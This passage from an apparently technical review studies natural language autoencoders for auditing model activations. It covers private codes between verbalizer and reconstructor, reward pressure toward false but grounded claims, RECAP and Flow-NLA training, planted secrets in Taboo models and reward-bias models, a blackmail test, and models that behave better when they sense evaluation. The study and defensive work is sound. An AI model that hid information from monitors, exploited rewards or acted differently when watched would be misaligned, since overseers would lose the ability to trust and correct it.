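| What the explanation does | Paraphrase test | Comparison of grounding with truth | Reader trained only on truthful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information in its choice of synonyms, with every claim true | Score falls | No sign of a code | Score falls |
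| Uses false claims as consistent signals | Score survives | Claims are grounded and false | Score falls |
| Carries information in which true claims it includes | Score survives | No sign of a code | Score falls if the choice carried much information |
| Adds false claims that the reconstructor ignores | Score survives | Claims are false but not grounded | Score hardly changes |

A reader trained on truthful text exposes the inverted code because it interprets the text literally. It is less useful for detecting idle confabulation, because it may still produce nearly the same reconstruction from "trademark" as from "copyright".

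Some evidence about the released NLAs comes from independent readers. Denamganaï reports a finding by Audrey Anurin that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, but with a loss equivalent to 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. For an NLA whose FVE had risen from 0.38 to 0.71, as it did for Gemma-3-27B, that loss would lower FVE to between 0.51 and 0.64.

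A reader that never trained with the verbalizer can still recover much of the information, which counts against the idea that the explanations are mainly a private code. The explanations relied heavily on invented quotations, so even these seem partly intelligible to other readers, perhaps because they imitate the source's style and subject. But up to 60 percent of the gain was lost, so there may still be some pair-specific conventions. The loss could also reflect ordinary differences between the two models, such as which details each represents most strongly.

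Swapping in a reconstructor trained for a different model may not expose a private code, because the second reconstructor was not trained on truthful text either. Anthropic's released NLAs share a warm-start recipe, so reconstructors for different models could learn to interpret the same consistent mistake in the same way.

Truthful training text is easy to produce for Dingeto's stories. For a real language model, researchers can write such text about the input but rarely about what the model believes or intends. Comparing grounding with truth has the same limitation. The paraphrase test does not require knowing the truth, so auditors can apply it to claims about motives, but it would not detect a pair of models that consistently used the wrong motive as a signal.

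Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen their NLAs drift into steganography since they introduced the warm start, but they think enough optimization would likely cause it eventually. Repeating the paraphrase test during training would reveal a code that depends on wording, but it could miss one that uses false claims as signals, because the loss from paraphrasing could stay flat.

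## Which training constraints narrow the gap?

The reconstruction score does not penalize any recoding, so anything that keeps an NLA's explanations close to the truth must come from another part of its training. Researchers have tried changing the starting point, the length of the text, the reward and the target model.

### What the drift penalty preserves

Let π₀(z|h) be the probability that the verbalizer writes text z for activation h just after the warm start, and π(z|h) the same probability later in training. Write r(h,z) for the reconstruction reward and β for the weight of the KL penalty. Training the verbalizer then maximizes

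J = E[ r(h,z) ] − β E[ log( π(z|h) / π₀(z|h) ) ]

where the second average is the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer. For a fixed reconstructor, the best verbalizer has a simple form:

π*(z|h) ∝ π₀(z|h) · exp( r(h,z)/β )

Now compare a true text T and a false text F for the same activation. Their odds are

π*(T|h) / π*(F|h) = [ π₀(T|h) / π₀(F|h) ] · exp( [r(h,T) − r(h,F)]/β )

If the two texts reconstruct equally well, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as after the warm start, so any preference for the true text comes from the warm start. A verbalizer that began by writing "the model is softening bad news" four times as often as "the model is hiding bad news" will keep that ratio, whichever is true.

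A small gain in reconstruction can override even a good start. Suppose the reward is the negative squared error and β is 0.01, the weight Bazzani and Mossing used. A false text whose squared error is lower by 0.02 then gains a factor of e², or 7.4, which reverses a four-to-one preference for the true one. (Many runs rescale the reward, for instance by taking the logarithm of the error, so the exact exchange rate varies.)

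When the reconstructor can also adapt, a recoded pair gets the same reconstruction reward as the original, and only the penalty differs. The penalty is large enough to rule out some codes. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer gives each token of an unreadable 150-token string a probability of one in a million. The penalty for always writing that string is 150 × 13.8, or about 2,070 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which is 20.7 units of reward at β = 0.01. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4, so no improvement in reconstruction could offset that. Reversing the meaning of most English words would bring a similarly large penalty. But swapping one obscure name for another adds no penalty if the warm-started verbalizer gave both the same probability.

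The experiments fit this analysis. Garbled text disappeared once Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start, but the pair that started from false summaries in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* still made almost entirely implausible statements at the end of training.

The penalty's value thus depends on what the verbalizer learns in the warm start, and it probably learns little there about motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used about 95 percent ordinary text for the warm start, partly because such text has no assistant whose thoughts Claude would have to guess. This seems a sensible way to limit Claude's biases. But an auditor mostly wants to know what an assistant is thinking during a conversation, and there the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to habits it formed on other material. For the open models, half of the activations in reinforcement learning came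 from chats, with no new summaries.

The penalty also makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Šekrst and Geld point out that it is designed to keep the prose fluent, so fluency isn't evidence of accuracy. They cite earlier work by Geld in which people judged whether an artificial agent was genuine from surface cues such as politeness and responsiveness.

### What a length limit removes

A length limit excludes uninformative text, such as the remarks about Carthage, as long as the verbalizer can replace it with something informative.

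A constraint on length does not exclude a false name that identifies the activation as well as the true one would, because the two names are about equally long. It can even favour a false statement over an accurate one. If an activation shows only that a singer's real name is coming, "his real name is Kristopher Ellis" is shorter than an explanation that the name is still undetermined, and it may produce an equally close reconstruction.

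A tighter word limit could make this worse, because the fewer words a verbalizer has, the more it gains from making each one carry information beyond its ordinary meaning. Jethani and colleagues' theorem about penalizing every extra selected feature doesn't apply directly, since an NLA's text can carry more information than a choice of pixels, but the pressure towards a code is similar.

### Rewarding a range of possible activations

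Flow-NLA, the denoising system that Lek and colleagues built, can reward details that don't change the average of the possible activations. Such details don't affect the ordinary score.

The method first standardizes the activation's entries to give a vector x, then mixes x with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_λ = a x + b ε, with a² + b² = 1 and λ = log(a²/b²)

A large λ means that x_λ is nearly clean, and a very negative λ means that it is nearly all noise. The reconstructor receives x_λ, the noise level and the explanation, and from these it estimates the noise. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

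R(h,z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ, for λ from −8 to 8

Apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, R is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to the true activation given the text. An explanation is rewarded for making the true activation more probable, even if it leaves several very different activations possible.

The reward's usefulness depends on the range of noise levels. An early version used one random noise level at a time. When the vector was almost clean, a matching and a mismatched explanation differed by only 0.003, because the reconstructor could recover the activation without using the text. Near pure noise, the difference was 0.625, but the reward there is almost the same as the ordinary one. In the final version, about 96 percent of the variation used to rank competing explanations comes from values of λ between −4 and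 4.

Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models, using the same judges as before. (Assertion risk is again the share of contradicted or unsupported claims.)

| Target model | Reward | Classification accuracy | Behaviour prediction (F1) | Assertion risk | Tokens in such claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
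| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA than with the ordinary reward. Flow-NLA left assertion risk near or below its warm-start level, whereas the ordinary reward raised it by up to 11 points. The explanations stayed about as useful for classification. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved for Gemma but worsened for the other two models. Writing defects increased under both rewards, by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation with Flow-NLA and by 0.71 to 1.00 with the ordinary reward.

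Flow-NLA does not exclude any false code in principle, since its reconstructor can undo a recoding just as an ordinary one can. The improvement must come from where training leads after the warm start. Perhaps rewarding the verbalizer for narrowing the possibilities does less to reinforce invented details that move a single guess in the right direction, but Lek and colleagues did not test this. They also changed the reconstructor's warm start and scored explanations with a running average of its parameters, and they warn against attributing the whole difference to the reward. Even in the best case, for Gemma, about three in five claims lacked support.

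### Rewarding agreement with the source

A more direct approach is to check the explanation against the text the target model was reading. One researcher did this with Qwen 3.6-27B by adding a second term to the reward. A program collects the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation and searches for each in the text. If the explanation mentions "Jungjong" and "1519" but only "1519" occurs in the text, the explanation scores 0.5.

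Over 800 further training steps, the average score more than tripled, while FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. Language-model judges preferred the resulting explanations 83.6 percent of the time. The same kind of panel had preferred explanations from after ordinary reinforcement learning to those from before it only 54.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The check excludes codes that use names from outside the source, but not codes built from names in the source, because the program only matches strings. "Jungjong arrested the war minister" passes if "Jungjong" and "war minister" both appear anywhere in the text, regardless of who arrested whom. The verbalizer could also use its choice of names as a signal. If a text contains ten names, mentioning one of them can convey up to 3.3 bits about something unrelated. The program also does not check claims about themes and motives,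 because they contain nothing to look up.

A better judge, such as the language model that Bazzani and Mossing used to reward true claims, would remove some of these weaknesses. But the source and the activation contain different things, which is a deeper problem for any reward based on the source.

Lek and colleagues decided against supervising the verbalizer with the source text because that would reward it for matching the text rather than the activation. In the rabbit poem, the explanation gave "Because he was a greedy rabbit" as a possible ending. This line revealed what the model was planning, but it appears nowhere in the prompt, so a check against the source would count it as made up and train the verbalizer to omit it. Such a check would also reward the verbalizer for correctly guessing a name from early in an article based on the topic, even if the activation held no trace of that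 name.

Basing the reward only on claims explicitly about the input would reduce the conflict. An explanation would then have to distinguish what is in the text from what the model predicts. Lucky guesses would still earn reward, and claims about the model's predictions would remain unchecked.

### Rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto tried to avoid using the source text at all by rewarding the verbalizer for grounding, meaning that the reconstruction depended on what it wrote. He used two methods on the released Qwen2.5-7B pair. One generated several explanations, kept those with the most grounded clauses and trained on them. The other used the grounding score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

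Both methods raised the score they were training on. Neither changed the result of the separate flip audit.

| Verbalizer | Grounded at 0.02 | Grounded at 0.05 | Grounded at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained on selected explanations | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

All the differences are within the margin of error. The reward scored whole clauses, and the verbalizer controlled where clauses began and ended. By merging sentences, it could change which text the reward counted without making any individual claim matter more. Rewarding each claim separately might prevent this, but it would not rule out private codes, whose false claims are grounded by definition.

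Choosing among finished explanations did little better. When Dingeto generated five explanations and had an outside judge pick the most truthful, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. A reward can only reinforce text that the verbalizer sometimes produces, and this verbalizer rarely produced a mostly true explanation.

### Changing the target model

If the activation does not contain a fact in a form that the verbalizer can use, better rewards for the verbalizer won't help. Dingeto therefore trained the target model. His first attempt moved its activations closer to their reconstructions so that explanation and activation would agree. They did, but the activations lost whatever the reconstructions had failed to capture. The model predicted text as well as before, but newly trained classifiers could no longer recover facts that had been readable from the activations.

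The method that worked is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches small extra outputs, called heads, to one layer of the target model. Each head takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and predicts a fact that the researchers have chosen in advance. Training minimizes

L_LM(θ) + w · L_heads(h(θ), y)

where θ stands for the target model's parameters, L_LM is its usual loss for predicting text, y holds the correct facts, and w sets the weight of the heads. Since the heads can read only simple linear patterns, the model has to store the chosen facts in that form. To make sure that the facts are readable by more than the heads, Dingeto measures success with linear probes, which are new classifiers of the same simple kind that he trains afterwards.

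In the synthetic stories, the probes recovered every chosen fact in all five runs, and the training raised language-modelling loss by 0.001 nats per token. Dingeto then trained new NLAs on these models. For the story about Mia, the forest and the compass, the new explanation got all three right, and changing any one of them lowered the reconstruction score by about a third.

Of 1,200 claims about facts that the activation could contain, 733 were false for an ordinary target model and none were false for the RECAP model. No private codes appeared in any of the RECAP runs. However, the stories also include two facts that appear only after the point where the activation was recorded, and of 800 claims about those, 698 were false for the ordinary model and 706 for the RECAP model. The verbalizer still made up facts that the activation could not contain, although the reconstruction no longer depended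 on them.

The recoding proof still applies to the NLA under RECAP, because the NLA still passes a text between two adaptable models. Dingeto argues that codes cannot form under RECAP because the heads read the activation directly, with no text in between, but this is true only of the heads. Codes probably failed to form instead because the warm start taught correct descriptions, the activation made them easy to produce under RECAP, and a code would have added nothing.

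### RECAP on a pretrained model

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M. Dingeto continued its training on 500 million tokens, with heads that predicted which of 64 common content words had appeared recently. Most of these words are usually absent, so a head can do well by always predicting "absent". To counter this, he gave the rarer "present" cases more weight. Without that weighting, a version with 512 words reduced its training loss but made nothing readable to a new probe.

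| Measure | Ordinary model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Stated words that were true | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| Recent words that the explanation stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that were grounded | 48% | 78% |

The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a present word than to an absent one, so 0.5 is chance. The estimated penalty for 64 words was 0.010 nats per token, which is not clearly different from zero. With 512 words, it rose to between 0.14 and 0.20.

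The explanations became much more truthful, but still only 44 percent of the stated words were true. Since 78 percent were grounded, at least a third were both grounded and false, compared with 42 percent for the ordinary model. RECAP may therefore have left much of the private code in place. The activation was no longer the main obstacle, since a probe on it was right about 80 percent of the time at the verbalizer's level of recall. Neither a larger reconstructor nor rewarding the verbalizer directly for true words closed the gap.

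RECAP also protects only the content its designers specified in advance. Words outside the chosen 64 were no easier to read than in the ordinary model. A program can automatically supply the correct answers for words in the text, but for a hidden goal, a developer would need training examples with a known answer and would have to suspect that kind of goal before training the model.

The protection also has to continue during further training. After 250 steps without the heads, the average AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was barely above the ordinary model's. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept it near 0.87. Even when a fact is readable, the model does not necessarily use it. When Dingeto intervened on the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

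### A reconstructor that cannot adapt

Freezing the reconstructor, or using one that has learned only from truthful text, would remove the premise on which the recoding proof depends.

No one has yet reported training an NLA entirely in this way, but Lek and colleagues used a frozen reconstructor to monitor a Flow-NLA run on Qwen. Its score rose from 0.332 after the warm start to 0.466 after 200 updates, so the verbalizer had learned something that a reconstructor could use without adapting. Meanwhile, the adapting reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on the new explanations but by only 5.7 on the old ones, so most of its progress was specific to the verbalizer's new way of writing. That could reflect a private convention or more practice with a new style.

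A frozen reader keeps any errors it learned in training. Denamganaï points to Off-Belief Learning, a method for training game-playing agents that must later cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each agent interprets its partner's moves as if a fixed, known strategy had produced them, so the two cannot develop private conventions. The nearest equivalent for an NLA would be a reconstructor that reads every text as if the warm-started verbalizer had written it. This would stop new codes from forming but preserve any errors in Claude's summaries.

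The verbalizer could also learn to exploit a frozen reader's mistakes by finding phrases that produce the right reconstruction for the wrong reasons. Šekrst and Geld define an independent check as one that the verbalizer could never have adapted to during training. By that standard, a reconstructor is no longer independent once its score is used as the reward. Researchers would need to check the result with another reader that was kept out of training.

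### Training on true and false accounts

Denamganaï proposes adding a discriminative term, which would reward the pair for scoring a true account of an activation above a false one. If s is the score of an account, the loss for one pair is

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(rival))

The loss is zero once the true account leads by the margin γ. In one experiment, making one claim false lowered the cosine by only about 0.0004. With a margin of 0.05, training would have to make that difference more than a hundred times as large to bring the loss to zero.

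Which codes this excludes depends on how the pair computes the score. If a trained listener reads the verbalizer's explanation and then chooses between the two English accounts, the explanation could still be in code, because the listener could decode it before choosing. The pair would have to communicate whether the topic is trademarks or copyright, but "copyright" could remain its word for trademarks. If the reconstructor instead scores the English accounts itself, by turning each into a vector and comparing it with the activation, the labels train it to interpret English words by their usual meanings. An inverted code would then fail, as long as the accounts resemble the explanations closely enough for the reconstructor to read both the same way.

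A better scoring method may also make the present reconstructor more useful. Denamganaï trained a small scoring function on its frozen output, and this function distinguished original explanations from cosmetically altered ones 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for the cosine. He has not yet tried it on rival accounts. He defines a cosmetic change as one that keeps every claim, so the function may have learned to recognize edited text rather than falsehood.

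The main obstacle to discriminative training is finding accounts that are known to be true. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own explanation is true, which limited his measurement of the reconstructor but would be a worse problem in training. If most of the verbalizer's claims were unsupported, training on this assumption would often teach the reconstructor to prefer one false claim to another simply because the verbalizer wrote it. Labels based on the transcript would avoid this, but they would have the same bias towards the source text as the entity check.

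For claims about the model's inner state, researchers could create the state themselves. Denamganaï suggests steering the model's activations while leaving the transcript unchanged, giving the model instructions that the reader of the transcript never sees, or fine-tuning it to have a known hidden aim. With each method, researchers have a true account and plausible rivals. But they would first have to confirm by other means that the model had acquired the intended state. A pair that learned to describe planted aims might also misdescribe an aim that arose on its own.

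## Which independent tests can check what an explanation says?

A test counts as evidence for a claim in an explanation only if it can fail when the claim is false and its result does not depend on conventions that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed together. The reconstruction score meets neither requirement.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate both with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A commission of experts appeared to confirm the ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioners' posture. Hans and his questioners shared a private code without knowing it, and more correct answers would not have exposed it as long as the questioners knew the answers.

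### Changing the state

An explanation that says what an internal state does also predicts what will happen if someone changes that state. In the Dallas experiment, replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had kept answering "Austin", that would have been evidence against the claim that the state stood for Texas.

The Texas and California features belonged to a second network, which researchers had trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. Šekrst and Geld note that the explanation therefore primarily describes the imitation. But the researchers measured the result in the original model's answer, so a misleading imitation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

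Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests by editing NLA explanations. When they changed the rabbit words to mouse words and steered with the difference, the rhyme changed about half the time. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a stricter version, they replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning.

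The word "mouse" appears in both the edited explanation and the new rhyme, so the steering may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions before the conversation included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number.

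The NLA's explanations mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed the reward words to penalty words in five explanations of a single token, the bracket that closes the reward code, and averaged the resulting differences. Adding this vector to the activation at that token made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number. But the behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

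Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state affects which number the model chooses, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs.

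The weaker reading seems right, but the steering vector may also work when the original explanation is wrong, because it comes from the difference between two texts. If the explanation had wrongly included a horse in the poem, changing the horse to a mouse might still have made the model write about mice. Researchers could measure how often this happens by making the same kind of edit to claims they know are false.

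An auditor could also test the rabbit claim without using the reconstructor, by taking the replacement vector from outside the pair. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, get such a vector for a phrase like "black hole" by telling the target model to keep the phrase in mind and recording its activations while it reads an unrelated sentence about Paris. Replacing one concept's vector with another's shifted the model's answers towards those that fit the new concept.

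Gong and colleagues also use these vectors to read activations, ranking candidate phrases by how well they match. Across five models, the right concept was among the top ten entries for 36.6 or 54.5 percent of 2,400 test items, depending on the version of the method. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

### A closer activation can have the wrong effect

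A reconstruction can lie close to the original activation and still have a substantially different effect on the model, as Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that the model would respond as if its prompt had been different, for instance if the user had added an opinion. One version learned to match the activations that the other prompt would have produced, while another learned to match the model's next-token predictions under that prompt.

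On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the version trained on activations closed 20.4 percent of the gap in predictions, while the version trained on predictions closed 47.8 percent. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, training on activations brought the activations closer but could leave the predictions further off than no edit. The network edits activations rather than describing them, so the figures do not carry over to NLAs. But they show that distance between activations cannot replace a test of behaviour.

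Im and colleagues also show how to use a trained tool without relying on it as proof. They gave the models stories about moral conflicts and added a user's suggestion that each story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 percent, but they found it openly acknowledged in only 113 of 500 responses. Their network's edits indicated that the suggestion acted largely through the question's tokens and through filler such as punctuation and line breaks.

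They then tested this hypothesis on the unmodified model by activation patching, replacing the activations at those positions with ones from a run without the suggestion. The model's predictions moved towards those it makes when the suggestion is absent. An auditor who ran an NLA only on the words that seemed important could have missed these positions.

### Several accounts can pass the same intervention

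Even a successful intervention may support more than one account of how a model works. For example, XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which are different mechanisms with the same outputs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They matched each step of a proposed mechanism to a group of neurons, then changed the neurons and checked that the output changed as the mechanism predicted. They tried only two mechanisms and found 159 different matches that passed perfectly, including some for each mechanism.

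Méloux and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, each of which allowed about 536 consistent interpretations on average. In a wider set of experiments, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model that does many things might allow fewer. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

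It is reasonable to accept an explanation that predicts behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations also fit, as long as they all agree in every situation that matters. Suppose a model refuses to help with a theft. It may want to avoid harm, or it may expect to be caught. Both explanations can pass every test in which the model believes it is being watched, but they differ about what it will do when it believes nobody is watching.

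To match a mechanism's steps to a network's activations, researchers need a map, which is a rule for converting activations into the mechanism's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

They confirmed this on untrained language models with random parameters. The task was to work out who receives something. For example, "Alice and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a book to" should be completed with "Alice". The models couldn't do this themselves, but a flexible enough map supplied the missing ability, so they passed 100 percent of the intervention tests for an algorithm that solves the task.

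Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be, since a simple map may miss the mechanism and a complex one may fit a mechanism that the model lacks. This objection applies less to the Dallas swap, because nobody trained the replacement to produce "Sacramento". But a reconstructor is a large nonlinear map. If developers trained it until edited explanations had the predicted effects on behaviour, those effects would no longer be good evidence for the explanations.

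### Predicting what the model will do

A true explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE to test this on behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE finds surprising responses to ordinary prompts, edits the prompts, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

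In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30 responses. A reader could have predicted this drop from an explanation that the names caused the error.

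Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, with and without access to an NLA, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour substantially. This test meets both requirements. The language model had never trained with the NLA, so an inverted code would have misled it, and the correct answer came from running the target model again.

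The NLA did not help. The table shows the AUC of the readers' predictions, where 0.5 is chance, for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Reader | Conversation only | With NLA explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

SAEs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) did not help either. None of the three tools helped with a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

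The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. They explicitly named the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of these edits and 30 percent of the edits that did not change it, but adding them to the reader's prediction from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

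The NLA's explanations could also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The explanations described listing famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is one. Gemma had actually copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The activation may well have represented a famous streamer, so the explanation could have described its content accurately while suggesting the wrong cause.

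In other cases, the NLA's explanations corrected the reader's prediction. Gemma had misread a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimizing it. Without the explanations, Opus predicted that removing the surrounding code would make the error disappear. The explanations repeated the same phrase about optimization at every token and didn't mention the context. With them, Opus correctly predicted that the error would remain.

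The explanations may still be true despite this null result. A true explanation provides no measurable benefit if the reader could have worked out the same thing from the conversation, and these readers were much more capable than the target models. Bazzani and Mossing found a benefit when the reader was Qwen3-8B itself, which guessed facts about writers better from explanations than from the writers' texts. That task required finding information in the activation, whereas CHIVE requires knowing what caused a behaviour, so the CHIVE result matters more to an auditor who wants to identify causes.

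### Planting the answer

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The psychologists could detect the mistake because they had recorded the original choice. Researchers can create a similar record for a language model by training it to have a secret they know.

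The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the invented Oxford study was such a model. It was trained to exploit 47 of the 52 reward-model biases the study listed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

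Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any training data, which the developers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. SAEs did not help in any configuration. An NLA also did not help when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, because simple searches found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a strange habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the motive behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

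The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who had used only that NLA might have missed the motive, so a model may still have a problem that an explanation doesn't mention.

Because the verbalizer is a copy of the audited model, it might still have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using "Taboo" models, each trained to conceal one secret word. They used NLAs built for the models as they were before that training, so the verbalizers had never learned the secrets.

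For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The prompts never mentioned the secret word or asked for it. With four explanations per difference, the NLAs recovered the word for most of the 20 Taboo models made from each original model. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the method worked without the Taboo model generating any text.

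Even when the correct answer is known, a test needs a baseline. As a control, the researchers counted how often the explanations for each model mentioned the other models' secret words. The verbalizers mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret was, so finding "book" in the explanations for the "book" model is hardly evidence.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, for example about finance. A grader scored an agent's account of each model's training from 1 to 5. Agents with NLA explanations averaged 2.67, while agents that could only ask the models a few questions averaged 1.80. Agents using two other methods for reading activations did better, at 3.18 and 3.55. The NLA explanations usually opened with a label for the genre of the text, and the agent tended to mistake this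 for the main finding.

Success with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves content in the activations that has no source in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt (a misleading parameter name, for example), so it does not seem out of place. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the successful audits and the CHIVE result.

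### Agreement with other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's explanations against other evidence in their case studies. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed features for "ends with 91" activating on the original problem and outweighing the tool's result.

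In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The developers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

This evidence supports the two hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence for the NLA than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of the NLA case studies to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. In every case, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a verbalizer is also a language model, and it could produce a good hypothesis from an activation's topic without reading the cause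 from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found strong general agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features. The features tend to be broader than the claims, so a feature for legal questions would fit both "trademark" and "copyright". Agreement also does not correct an error if both methods respond to the same misleading cue.

### "The model believes it is being tested"

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

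To study such claims, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted the response as aware if a grading model found awareness of an evaluation in at least one of them. The grader agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 97 percent of 186 explanations. They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.
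- They steered the model with vectors derived from prompts about being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, although some of the differences were within the noise.

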